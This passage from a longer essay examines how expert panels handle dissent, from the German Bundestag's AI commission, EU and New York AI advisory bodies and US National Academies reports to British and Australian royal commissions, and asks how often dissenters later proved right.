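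The final report of October 2020 has about 800 pages. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled a shorter edition for trade unionists, counted 71 signed dissents (*Sondervoten*, or "special votes") in it and six replies to them. That is nearly two dissents per member.

Despite this, almost every party in parliament voted for the report. The weekly newspaper Jungle World reported that only the Left party abstained. Members evidently used special votes to attach reservations to a report they were otherwise willing to support. Dissent seems closer to a routine part of drafting in the Bundestag than at the National Academies, where even a single dissent is notable.

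Who nominated the experts probably helps explain the dissent. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, a membership list, groups the outside experts by parliamentary group. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig appears with the Left, her colleague Hannah Bast with the Greens and Aljoscha Burchardt with the liberal Free Democrats. The list doesn't show that the experts followed a party line. But opposition parties have a reason to record their differences with the government before an election, and they had experts available to help. Readers would then have to work out whether a given special vote reflected a scientific dispute, a party's programme or, quite possibly, both.

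Some of the disagreements were about values. In December 2019 the Bundestag's project group on the economy published a summary, *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), that called for start-up ecosystems, shared data and ambitious "moonshot" projects. In a one-sentence footnote, an unnamed minority challenged the premise of the whole summary, objecting that support should go only to AI that serves the common good rather than to AI as such.

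Petra Sitte, a Left MP on the commission, gave a similar reason for her party's abstention. In a press release that Jungle World quotes, she complained that the commission had no proposals for basing AI on a different European idea of social and democratic values. She thought the commission was wrong to focus on national economic advantage and to define Europe's development only in terms of competition with the United States and China.

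The commission's scope had a larger effect on what it could say about risk. In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the commission wrote that no AI system came anywhere near human abilities. It noted that scientists disputed how close AI could ever get, but considered such progress very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on "weak" AI that was already in use or seemed realistic within a few years.

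Many experts would have agreed with the forecast in 2020, but it has held up poorly. It also shows how a panel can acknowledge a disagreement in the field and then treat it as irrelevant to the rest of its report. A member who worried about much more capable systems could have written a special vote, but it would have had to object to a missing chapter, which is harder to write than an objection to a recommendation and easier for the majority to ignore.

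For the risks within its scope, the commission recommended strict requirements only for high-risk applications and warned against treating all AI systems with suspicion.

### What a large number of dissents does to the reader

At two minutes a page, the German report takes about 27 hours to read, and Schröder and Röspel admit that it is hardly possible to keep an overview of it. Their edition reprints passages they judged relevant to the world of work, and they say that one of their criteria was Schröder's personal preferences. The edition is useful, but it means that the readers most likely to care about AI at work received the report after two panel members had reframed it.

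Schröder also provides a rare measure of how much influence a member had on the majority text. A former board member of the union ver.di, he gave the report a traffic-light rating on 21 of the union's demands. By his count, the commission fully met 15, partly met four and did not meet two, which were state-supported part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. The demands it met include a ban on autonomous weapons and a compulsory check for dangers before anyone deploys an AI system.

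He scored his own work, so he may have been generous. But a special vote records only what a member failed to win in negotiation. A member who won 15 arguments and lost two would look, to someone who read only the dissents, as if the majority had overruled them. The failure on whistleblowers is more interesting than its place near the bottom of a union checklist suggests, because insiders are often the first to know about a dangerous system.

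Readers who skip special votes can miss ideas that later succeed. An earlier Bundestag commission on the internet could not agree on net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all traffic equally. According to a magazine article from FIfF, an association of German computer scientists, a legal guarantee of net neutrality got into the project group's report only as a special vote by the opposition parties. In 2015, the European Union adopted rules to protect equal treatment of internet traffic, though the special vote may have had nothing to do with that.

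Special votes are not general practice on German panels. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, a commission for the economics ministry, published *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), a report on competition and AI. The commission adopted its recommendations as a body, with a general disclaimer, much like the UN's, that they do not necessarily reflect the views of individual members or their organisations. A ministry that wants usable advice has less reason than an opposition party to collect objections.

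### Red lines in Brussels

The European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. That month, one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the process in a *Der Tagesspiegel* newspaper article titled "Ethics washing made in Europe".

Metzinger had worked on the group's "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. His examples included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, the group's chair, the former Nokia president Pekka Ala-Pietilä, first asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and other members then insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. The published guidelines discuss these uses as "critical concerns". Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best available anywhere,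 which makes his account more believable.

He may have had a formal alternative to the newspaper. Under the European Commission's standard rules for its expert groups, which date from 2016, members who vote against a report or abstain can annex a document with their reasons. If the AI group followed these rules, its members had that right, but only when the group held a vote. The rules also call for consensus as far as possible, and a group that negotiates its text until people stop objecting may never vote. The guidelines themselves have only a general disclaimer that members support the overall framework but not necessarily every statement.

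The group's defenders can reasonably argue that it postponed the red lines rather than abandoning them. In a second document in June 2019, the group recommended banning the mass-scale scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act now prohibits certain kinds of social scoring. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it does not support the same argument about autonomous weapons. Metzinger's description of the meetings is as hard to check as Stone's, but anyone can compare the wording of the documents.

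### The New York task force and its shadow report

New York City set up a task force in 2018 to advise on automated decision systems, software that city agencies use to make decisions about residents or help officials make them. The members did not know which systems the city had. In April 2019 two of them, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, complained to the city council that the task force could not do its job without this information.

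The city published the official report in November 2019. A few weeks later the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report edited by Rashida Richardson. It gives a critical account of the process and its own recommendations. AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker had sat on the task force.

The law behind the task force neither provided for minority statements nor forbade them. The city can also partly defend itself by pointing to what the law required, which was recommendations on procedures, such as how residents could request an explanation of a decision, and not an audit of particular systems. The law did not compel agencies to hand over all the information that members might want. In principle, a panel can design a complaints procedure without seeing the software that people will complain about, but the procedure is likely to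 be vague.

In a dissent annex, the members could have recorded that they had not seen the systems, but they could not have supplied the missing analysis. The shadow report had other advantages, since its authors could choose their own questions and did not need the city's approval. However, the official report came out first and could not mention the shadow report, so anyone who downloads only the official report will not learn that the other one exists.

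### What were the members objecting to?

None of these dissenters offered a rival estimate of how likely or how bad a harm would be. Haven and her colleagues objected to the committee's values and omissions, as did Sitte and the minority in the German project group. Metzinger disagreed about how firmly to rule things out. In New York, the problem was access to evidence. Ciarán Seoighe's entries in the 2024 international report concerned tone and coverage. Some of the 71 special votes in the German report may well concern the size of a particular risk, but the objections that reached the public were about the purpose of AI policy.

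So none of these panels is a real counterpart to the invented panel of twelve that split over a probability. The simplest explanation is that they published no probabilities for members to dissent from. Disagreement over whether a report is about the right subject is more likely to last until sign-off, because it leaves fewer ways to compromise than disagreement over whether the report understates a danger, which members can usually settle with stronger wording.

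So far, dissent channels have revealed more about arguments over framing than about how worried experts really are. The disputed framing usually stayed in the report concerned, and dissenters could at best hope for a change in the next one.

### Voting rules for the EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act is the body whose members are most likely to disagree about the size of a risk. They may have to decide whether an AI model is dangerous enough to warrant a formal alert to the AI Office, and experts with the same values could easily reach different answers.

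The regulation that governs the panel leaves most of the procedure to the panel's own rules. According to Springlex's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), an unofficial copy of the relevant article, the Secretariat proposes these rules and the panel adopts them by a simple majority of its members, with the Secretariat's agreement. The rules must cover how the panel carries out its tasks and how it votes, and they must be publicly available on a European Commission website. The panel must review them at least every two years.

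Article 8 does not mention minority positions, whereas the 2016 rules for expert groups give dissenting members the right to annex their reasons. Article 8's list of topics is not exhaustive, so the panel could add a similar right unless the Secretariat refuses.

Article 8 does mention a "silence procedure", a method common in EU institutions in which an official circulates a draft with a deadline and treats it as approved unless members object in time. This saves meetings but can change the result. Suppose 25 of a panel's 60 members support a draft, five oppose it and 30 do not reply. If the draft needs a majority of all members, it fails because it has fewer than 31 votes. Under a silence procedure that allows a few objections, it passes, and 55 of the 60 experts appear to have agreed. Under a stricter version, one objection is enough to block it. Article 8 leaves these details open.

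A proposed alert that fails to win a majority is a bigger problem than one adopted despite a minority's objections. If 30 of the 60 members want to warn the AI Office about a model and the other 30 do not, the panel sends no alert, so there is no majority text to dissent from. Unless the rules provide for publishing the vote or the reasons of the members who wanted the alert, people outside the panel may never learn that half of its experts thought a warning was necessary.

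## What became of dissents in National Academies reports?

The US National Academies have printed dissents for decades, so some can now be checked against later evidence. The dissenters in four well-known reports from 1980 to 2004 have a mixed record. One was closer to later estimates than his committee was, and another was much further away. Two others raised doubts about traffic deaths that have held up fairly well, and one defended a claim about guns that later research has not supported. The remaining dispute was about how cautious a regulator should be, which evidence alone can't settle.

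### How a committee comes together

Staff collect suggestions for committee members from many sources. Sponsors can suggest members but don't choose them. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list. The public then has 20 days to comment on it, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Committees usually have 10 to 20 members, all unpaid, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

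At the first meeting, members tell one another in closed session about their financial ties and their past public statements on the subject. If the committee looks lopsided, the Academies usually add members, according to the booklet that the EPA reprinted. So the Academies deliberately bring together people who are likely to disagree and ask them for one report.

After each closed meeting, the Academies post a short summary that lists who attended and which topics they discussed, but not the arguments. Every member must be satisfied with the draft before outside reviewers see it, and again at sign-off. The reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the findings, not whether they agree with them. According to the standard wording in the Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), the finished report "represents the position of the National Academies".

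### The rule on dissent

The most detailed rule is in an older, undated set of review guidelines that the EPA reprinted. The committee should first deal with disagreements "forthrightly" in the report itself. As a last resort, a member may write a dissent of up to 5,000 words, which goes in an appendix. The introduction and the table of contents must both refer to the dissent.

A dissent may not misrepresent the majority, contain inaccuracies or address issues outside the study's charge (its statement of task). The last limit matters most because, like the Medicaid commission's rule, it may prevent a member from objecting that the committee answered the wrong questions. If the guidelines had applied to Deborah Stone in 1991, they might have barred her complaint that the disability report barely discussed prenatal testing, depending on how the charge was worded.

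Dissents also get a lighter review than the majority text. Dissenters receive the reviewers' comments and should consider them but, unlike the committee, don't have to answer in writing. This means dissenters don't have to satisfy reviewers who side with the majority, but also that readers should probably trust the figures in a dissent a little less than those in the majority text.

It is unclear whether the rule still applies. In December 2016 the National Academies told the public that each member had the right to issue a dissenting opinion. A later version of the same text, on a copy of the National Academy of Engineering website, keeps the passages on closed meetings and sign-off but omits that sentence. The word "dissent" doesn't appear in the National Academies' statement of principles, *Process* page or current review guidelines.

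The right may survive in practice, or in the separate policy on study committees that *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* links to. The Academies have kept such rules internal before. Their 2005 booklet refers to special guidelines for studies of risk, including how to handle minority opinions, and says they are on the Academies' internal website. A new member who reads only the main public pages today will learn that all authors must approve the final draft, but not what happens if one refuses.

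### Radiation risk in 1980

*The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980) is usually called BEIR III, after the committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations that wrote it for the EPA. Much of the evidence came from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it was clearest for people who had received large doses. Regulators needed to know the risk from small ones. The members disagreed about how to get from one to the other, and they had three candidate formulas, where D is the dose and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

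- linear: extra risk = aD
- pure quadratic: extra risk = bD²
- linear-quadratic: extra risk = aD + bD²

Cutting the dose to a tenth cuts the risk to a tenth under the linear model and to a hundredth under the pure quadratic model. If the two models agree at 100 rads (the unit of dose then in use), they therefore differ tenfold at 10 rads. The gap was wider in the committee's calculations. The table gives the extra cancer deaths if a million people each received a single dose of 10 rads. About 164,000 of them would die of cancer even without the exposure.

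| Model | Who preferred it | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Edward Radford, the chair | 1,671 | 5,014 |
| Linear-quadratic | Many of the members | 766 | 2,255 |
| Pure quadratic | Harald Rossi | 95 | 276 |

The lower estimates come from a model in which radiation adds a fixed number of cancers each year, and the higher ones from a model in which it multiplies the natural cancer rate, which rises with age.

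Radford's dissent was unusual because he chaired the committee. In 1979 the Academy had released an earlier version of the report, which relied on the linear model and which he favoured, but withdrew it after other members objected. A smaller group then reworked the cancer estimates, and Radford dissented from the new version. Rossi's critique followed Radford's 28-page statement, and a third member, Edward Webster, added comments on the issues that had divided the committee.

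The majority answered both men by putting their models in the main text. The letter that accompanied *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* to the head of the EPA names both dissenters and the model each favoured, and says that the committee as a whole, whatever its members' preferences, considered the treatment of all three models fair. This made the dissents unusually visible, because an official who read only the letter and the cancer tables would have known that the experts disagreed and roughly by how much.

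Later evidence has been more favorable to Radford's position. The fifth committee in the series reported in 1990, and its chair, Upton, wrote in *Health Effects of Low-Level Ionizing Radiation* that the risk was somewhat larger than earlier estimates. The committee estimated about 800 extra cancer deaths for every 100,000 people exposed to 10 rads, or 8,000 per million, which is higher than every number in the table.

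The curve also turned out to be closer to a straight line. The National Research Council's *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiations* (1998) compares the models by their "crossover dose", the dose at which the linear and quadratic terms contribute equally. A linear model fitted the data for solid cancers best, but the data did not rule out a crossover dose of 1 gray (100 rads). If that were the crossover dose, a straight line drawn down from the risk at 1 gray would overstate the risk at low doses by a factor of two.

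The best estimate for leukaemia was that the linear and quadratic terms are equal at 0.7 gray, so the risk does have a quadratic component, as Rossi thought. But at 10 rads, or 0.1 gray, the quadratic term is only 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh, of the linear term. The linear term, which Rossi's model left out, therefore supplies seven eighths of the extra risk at that dose.

The seventh committee kept a linear model for solid cancers and a linear-quadratic one for leukaemia in the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*. The EPA still bases its standards on a linear model with no safe threshold. Some researchers reject that model and argue that very low doses are harmless or even beneficial. Population studies can't easily settle the dispute because the effects at those doses are so small.

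Radford may have been partly lucky. In the 1980s, scientists recalculated the doses that the bomb survivors had received, which changed the estimates considerably, and nobody on the committee had those figures in 1980. Still, the case is a useful warning against treating opposite dissents as evidence for the majority's number. That number can look sensible when one member says it is too low and another says it is too high, but here the later estimate was outside the whole range.

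### Rival appendices in 1994

Congress requested the next report, the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The EPA had to regulate 189 air pollutants, and for many of them it lacked good data on cancer in humans. It filled the gaps with default assumptions, for example that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can also cause it in people. The report was supposed to advise the agency on how to choose its defaults and when to abandon them.

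The committee considered two principles. The first, "plausible conservatism", would have the EPA use models that have scientific support and are unlikely to underestimate the true risk by much. The second would have it aim for the estimate most likely to be true. The main text of the National Academies report states that the members debated this at length and reached no consensus. It also treats the choice as partly a policy decision that science can inform but not settle.

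An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose scientists give a 90% chance to a model in which a pollutant causes cancer in 1 of every 100,000 people exposed, and a 10% chance to a model in which it causes cancer in 1 of every 1,000. If a million people are exposed, the most likely number of cancers is 10. A cautious regulator who considers the second model plausible would plan for 1,000. The expected number is

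(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 1,000) = 109

All three figures come from the same scientific beliefs, so two members could agree on every fact about the pollutant and still recommend numbers a hundredfold apart.

The report has an appendix for each side. At the committee's request, Finkel (1994) wrote the 28-page *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* on behalf of the members who wanted caution built in. Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in the 12-page *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They argued that Finkel's approach would increase the role of "conservative value judgments" at the expense of the best available science, and called their appendix "a different framing of the issue".

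Neither appendix is really a dissent annex, because there was no majority position on the point to dissent from. The arrangement has a lot to recommend it, since neither side had to write as the loser and each had to face a named opponent in the same volume. However, readers don't learn how many members supported each side, and Finkel had more than twice as much space.

No later experiment could show which side was right. Data on a particular chemical can show that a default was too cautious or not cautious enough for that chemical, but not how a regulator should weigh the two kinds of mistake. The argument didn't shut Finkel out of the Academies' work. He served on the committee for the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions*, the Academies' later review of EPA risk assessment. *Science and Decisions* advised the agency to keep using defaults and to depart from one only when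 an alternative was clearly superior. This is closer to Finkel's side in practice, although it doesn't adopt his principle.

### Fuel economy and traffic deaths in 2002

In the 2002 report on fuel economy standards, committee members disagreed about an estimate of traffic deaths. Carmakers had made cars smaller and lighter in the late 1970s and early 1980s, partly to meet the standards. All but two members concluded that this had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 additional traffic deaths in 1993, or roughly 3% to 6% of the US total.

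The two were David Greene, a transport researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Maryann Keller, a car industry analyst. In *A Dissent on Safety Issues*, which ran to about eight pages, they argued that the data couldn't support a rival count, and they didn't offer one. Heavier cars tend to have older drivers, for instance, so a comparison of heavy and light cars is partly a comparison of older and younger drivers. Heavier cars also tend to be larger and more powerful, which makes it hard to tell whether weight, size or power matters.

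Location causes a similar problem. Pedestrian deaths are concentrated in dense cities, where small vehicles are also more common. In Washington, D.C., pedestrians made up 42% of traffic deaths. An analyst who ignored location could blame small cars for deaths that had more to do with city streets.

The majority kept its estimate and wrote no separate reply. But the finding itself includes the words "all but two members", in both the summary and the chapters, so nobody could quote it in full without revealing the split. Those few words probably help readers more than the appendix does. The U.S. Senate hearing record also lists Greene among the four members who accompanied the committee's chair, Paul Portney, along with Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

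Later users of the report took quite different messages from it. Charles Lave, a former member of the committee, wrote in *A New CAFE* that it had found safety-enhancing improvements in fuel economy to be possible. Seven years later, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2009), summarized one of the findings in the contents list of a federal rule as a warning that much higher standards would harm safety unless the government reformed them. The two accounts are compatible, since the committee had recommended reforms. Neither mentions the two dissenters, although a contents list has little room for such detail.

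On the evidence since then, Greene and Keller's caution looks reasonable. In *Effect of Fuel Economy on Automobile Safety*, Ahmad and Greene explain that a heavier vehicle protects the people inside it but endangers everyone else, so making the whole fleet lighter need not increase total deaths. In national data, they found fewer traffic deaths in years with better fuel economy. However, Greene was himself a dissenter, and a correlation over time is weak evidence about causes. In a more independent study in 2017, the economists Antonio Bento, Kenneth Gillingham and Kevin Roth estimated that the standards had on balance reduced deaths.

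Researchers have also tried to separate the effects of a vehicle's mass from those of its size, which was difficult with the older data. Van Auken, an engineer who has worked on this since the early 2000s, notes that regulators cited his results when they evaluated newer standards. Those standards set each vehicle's target by its footprint, the area between its wheels, so a carmaker gains little by shrinking its cars. This removed much of the reason for the original argument, but it doesn't establish how many people died in 1993, and the majority's range could still be right for cars of that period.

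### Right-to-carry laws in 2004

*Firearms and Violence*, a 2004 National Research Council report, covered an already bitter dispute over right-to-carry laws, which require officials to issue a concealed-handgun permit to any adult who meets certain basic conditions. In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard published a study that found the laws deter violent crime and estimated that murders fell by about 8%. Critics responded within months. *Unintended Consequences*, by the Violence Policy Center, a group that campaigns for gun control, includes a bibliography of the critics' studies.

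The committee re-analysed the data and concluded that the existing evidence did not show whether the laws raised crime, lowered it or did neither. The estimates changed too much when researchers added years of data or adjusted for different factors, such as poverty and the age of the population.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist known for his work on policing, agreed with this for most crimes but not for murder. In a dissent of a few pages, he argued that nearly all the studies that adjusted for other factors pointed to fewer murders, and that the committee had given too much weight to unadjusted estimates. He compared these estimates to a study that finds more crime in cities with more police and concludes that police cause crime.

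The rest of the committee printed a reply, about as long as the dissent, right after it. They accepted that researchers must adjust for other factors, but objected that no statistical test can establish which set of factors is correct, and that some reasonable choices made the effect on murder disappear. Printing the two texts together reduces a political quarrel to a fairly narrow question about method, on which a reader with some statistics can form a view in half an hour.

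Research since then has mostly gone against Wilson. John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber estimated in 2019 that, ten years after a state adopted a right-to-carry law, its violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. The estimate covers all violent crime, so it doesn't directly test a claim about murder alone, and Lott disputes work of this kind. But the case that the laws reduce murder is weaker now than it was in 2004.

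It is harder to say whether the majority was right. "We can't tell yet" is a claim about the evidence available at the time, so a later study with better data and methods doesn't refute it. A majority that declines to answer is much less likely to look foolish twenty years later than a dissenter who gives an answer, so comparing their records is a little unfair to the dissenter.

### The 1956 genetics panel

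In 1956 another Academy panel chose to keep its disagreement out of sight. The geneticists on the panel had to recommend a maximum dose of radiation for the public at the height of the controversy over nuclear testing. They recommended that people's reproductive organs should receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by the age of 30. (For this purpose a roentgen is about the same as a rad.)

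The panel members agreed on the limit but not on how much harm it would prevent. Their estimates of genetic damage differed widely, and Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, reconstructs how they weighed describing those differences accurately against the benefits of agreement. Worries about their credibility and authority shaped the outcome. The public got a joint position and could not see how far apart the members had been.

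Beatty considers why experts might hide their disagreements, in passages quoted in *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. One possible reason is paternalistic. Experts may think the public is better off hearing a single voice, as parents do when they hide their arguments about child-rearing. Another is to protect their own standing, since experts who openly contradict one another may stop looking like experts. In a later article with Alfred Moore, Beatty returned to the question of when a group may claim consensus.

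Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist and long-standing critic of the linear model, judged the panel much more harshly. In a 2015 article quoted by Atomic Insights, a blog on nuclear power, he accused it of scientific misconduct, alleging that it had doctored its estimates to hide "profound uncertainties" and get its recommendations accepted. A charge of fabrication needs proof of intent, which Beatty's account doesn't require, because well-meaning people who believed that the public needed a clear limit could have produced the same report.

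Whatever the motive, the harm to readers was similar. Studies of the children of atomic bomb survivors have not found a clear increase in inherited disease, so the members with lower estimates may have been nearer the truth. But an official who wanted to take them seriously in 1956 could not have known how low their estimates were. In 1980 the Academy faced a comparable split on a closely related subject and printed all three models. The limit of 10 roentgens might well have survived publication of the differing estimates, because members with very different estimates had all been willing to support it.

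### The Academies' reports on AI

No dissent has come to light in the Academies' recent reports on AI. Kearney's feature on the Academies' website, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, highlights two consensus reports from 2025, one on the future of work and one on the benefits and biosecurity risks of AI in the life sciences. It also lists a 2026 "rapid expert consultation" on AI and cybersecurity. The feature mentions no disagreement among their authors, and none seems to have attracted attention elsewhere.

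This is weak evidence, because an institution is unlikely to report a quarrel in its own news feature, and a short appendix can go unnoticed. As with the UN panel, an absence of dissents would also be hard to interpret, because the Academies' main public pages no longer advertise the right to dissent. A split would matter most on questions of judgment like those in the biosecurity and cybersecurity reports, which address how much AI helps an attacker and how soon that might change.

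### Which dissents people remember

The four cases are not a random sample. In the mid-2000s the Academies produced 200 to 300 reports a year. Even at 200 a year, they would have produced about 5,000 from 1980 to 2004. These four are familiar because they dealt with radiation, pollution, cars and guns, subjects with organised interests on both sides and lawyers looking for passages to quote.

The selection could distort the picture in either direction. People like to retell stories of lone experts who turned out to be right, so correct dissents may be easier to find. But an advocacy group can also keep a bad dissent in circulation for years because it is useful to the group. Dissents on dull subjects are forgotten whether they were right or wrong.

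The sample also leaves out objections that never reached an appendix, such as those from members who persuaded the committee or gave up. To find out how often dissenters are right, someone would have to list every dissent the Academies printed over about a decade and score each one against the majority's claim on the same point. That would take a graduate student perhaps a year, and it would be more informative than these four cases.

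## What became of minority reports in royal commissions and accident inquiries?

Later data can sometimes settle who was right in a National Academies dispute. Members of royal commissions argue more often about what a government should do, and whether the government followed a dissent is not a very good test of its merit. In 1999, for example, two members of a British royal commission wrote a dissent of a few pages that prevailed in England but not in Scotland.

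In seven well-known inquiries between 1909 and 2023, some members wrote separately from the rest. The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger was the only one in which a dissenter clearly won an argument about facts, and he was also the most famous scientist involved. In the other six, dissenters mostly succeeded when they wanted something cheap or convenient for the government.

### Who signs a royal commission's report

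A royal commission is a temporary inquiry that a government appoints in the name of the Crown, in Britain or another country with the same monarch, such as Australia. The Crown appoints commissioners by name, and they sign the report as individuals. Unlike a National Academies report, it has no permanent institution endorsing it. A commissioner who disagrees can therefore sign with a reservation, add a note of dissent or write a whole minority report without stopping the others from publishing. Other public inquiries in Britain and the United States handle disagreement similarly but tend to involve more negotiation. The US commission on the 2008 financial crisis limited the number of pages its dissenters could fill, and the Warren Commission on President Kennedy's assassination settled on compromise wording.

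### Beatrice Webb and the Poor Law

Under the English Poor Law, local boards supported destitute people, often only if they entered a workhouse. A royal commission studied the system from 1905 to 1909 and produced two reports. Charles Loch, Helen Bosanquet and Octavia Hill wrote the majority report, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Royal Commission on the Poor Laws published*. All three belonged to the Charity Organisation Society, which worried that careless relief would make people dependent.

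Four members of the Poor Law Commission signed its minority report: the clergyman Russell Wakefield, the trade unionist Francis Chandler, the Labour politician George Lansbury and the social researcher Beatrice Webb. The majority wanted to reform poor relief but keep it under a single authority in each area. *The Minority report of the Poor law commission* (Wakefield, Chandler and colleagues, 1909) proposed breaking the system up. Health authorities would look after the sick, education authorities would look after children, and a national ministry would organise the labour market. The aim was to prevent destitution before anyone needed relief.

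Webb's husband, Sidney, wrote much of the text, though he was not on the commission. One critic complained in 1910 that the main author had neither attended the meetings nor heard the evidence. The Webbs published their own edition of the report and set up a National Committee to Promote the Break-up of the Poor Law to campaign for it.

The government accepted neither set of recommendations. Instead, it introduced health insurance in 1911, and Poor Law institutions continued to treat uninsured people, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity.

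The minority report owes its reputation to what happened decades later. Gregory argues in *Poverty from Workhouse to the Welfare State* that it created the foundations of the modern welfare state. William Beveridge worked on it as a young researcher and in 1942 wrote the plan for Britain's postwar system of social insurance. A London School of Economics blog post quotes him as saying that his own report "stemmed from what all of us had imbibed from the Webbs".

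Beveridge presumably knew what had influenced him, but he credited the Webbs, who had written and lectured for half a century, and not the minority report in particular. LSE also has a slight stake in the story, since the Webbs helped to found it and Beveridge later ran it. And Beveridge built his plan on compulsory insurance, which the Webbs had opposed in 1911. Parliament did not end the Poor Law until 1948, after two world wars and a depression, so it is hard to say how much the 1909 minority report, signed by four commissioners, contributed.

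### Half of the Warnock committee dissented

The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a British committee of inquiry on fertility treatment and embryo research, which reported in 1984. It was not a royal commission, but its members could dissent in much the same way. The report ends with three expressions of dissent:

- Two members, Wendy Greengross and David Davies, wanted licensed non-profit agencies to be able to arrange surrogacy. The majority wanted to ban all agencies.
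- Three members opposed any research on human embryos.
- Four members, including Greengross again, accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but not on embryos that scientists had created for the purpose.

That makes eight dissenters on a committee of 16. Readers can also work out from the signatures that seven members opposed creating embryos for research, so at most nine supported it. The committee therefore came within two votes of the opposite recommendation.

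In October 1984 ministers told Parliament that they had set aside time for public debate because opinions differed so strongly, and cited the committee's own divisions in support, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

Parliament acted quickly on surrogacy but did not follow the majority. The committee had recommended making it a crime for agencies or health professionals to provide surrogacy services, while exempting private individuals (Hansard, 1984). In 1985 Parliament banned only commercial agencies. Non-profit agencies stayed legal, roughly as Greengross and Davies had wanted, but without the licensing. Their dissent may not deserve much credit for this, because the law followed a newspaper uproar over a British woman who had carried a baby for money. The rules that came out of the report lasted more than 30 years, according to Women's Legal Landmarks' *Warnock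 Report (1984)* (2017). In 2023 the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland proposed regulated non-profit surrogacy organisations, which is closer still to the 1984 dissent.

Opponents of embryo research also nearly won. Early in 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. In 1990 Parliament allowed licensed research up to the 14th day of an embryo's development, including on embryos created for research. Warnock later said the six years between the report and the law had given the public time to get used to the idea, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*. If she was right, the dissenters may have helped the majority by giving ministers a reason to wait. The law was still in force, with amendments, when Cave reviewed it in 2022.

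None of this shows which members were right, because they disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, which no later experiment could settle.

### One note of dissent and two governments

The Royal Commission on Long Term Care had to recommend how Britain should pay for the care of frail older people. Its main proposal in 1999 was that personal care, such as help with bathing and feeding, should be free whether the health service or the local council provided it. People would still pay for accommodation according to their means. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2000) gives the extra cost as £1.1 billion a year.

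Two commissioners, David Lipsey and Joel Joffe, signed a note of dissent. According to the Health Foundation, they objected to the cost to taxpayers and argued that the money would do more good if spent on better services. They proposed a £300 million subsidy instead, a little over a quarter of the majority's figure.

In 2000 the government agreed to make nursing care free in England but refused to do the same for personal care. Scotland's new parliament made personal care free for people aged 65 and over from 2002.

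This is about as close to an experiment as the history of minority reports gets. London and Edinburgh had the same report and the same dissent, and Labour led both governments, so the quality of Lipsey and Joffe's argument can't explain why the two governments chose differently. The difference must lie mostly in the politics. The Treasury in London didn't want to pay for free care. In Scotland, Labour governed in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who supported free care, and the new parliament had reason to show that it could do something different.

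The dissent probably still mattered in England, because a minister who wants to reject a royal commission's recommendations needs a respectable reason, and two commissioners had supplied one, along with a cheaper plan. But the argument continued at least until another commission reported in 2011.

Events in Scotland have not clearly proved either side right. Stewart Sutherland, who had chaired the royal commission, reviewed the Scottish policy in 2008 and found it popular but underfunded by about £40 million a year. The shortfall partly supports the warning about cost, but not the claim that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

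### Three commissioners against three in Australia

Australia's disability royal commission published a 12-volume report with 222 recommendations in September 2023. Its six commissioners split evenly on special schools, so there was no majority text to dissent from.

Commissioners Barbara Bennett, Rhonda Galbally and Alastair McEwin wanted to close all special schools over 28 years. There would be no new enrolments by 2031 and no special schools by 2051, according to The Educator's *Disability report challenges school segregation*. The Goulburn Post quotes the three as writing that segregated education "stems from, and contributes to, the devaluing of people with disability". The chair, Ronald Sackville, and two colleagues, Andrea Mason and John Ryan, thought a phase-out was neither necessary nor appropriate. They believed that a small group of children, or their parents, would always prefer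 these schools.

The two sides used different terms for what they were arguing about, and each term partly assumed a conclusion. In the Disability Royal Commission's summary, the first group writes of "special/segregated education" and the second of "non-mainstream schools".

The commissioners' backgrounds may matter too. The Grattan Institute's *Include, don't segregate, people with disability* points out that the commissioners with disabilities were among those who supported the phase-out. The article also calls it "frankly bewildering" that no hearing focused on special schools. More evidence might not have changed anyone's mind, but it would have helped readers judge between the two positions.

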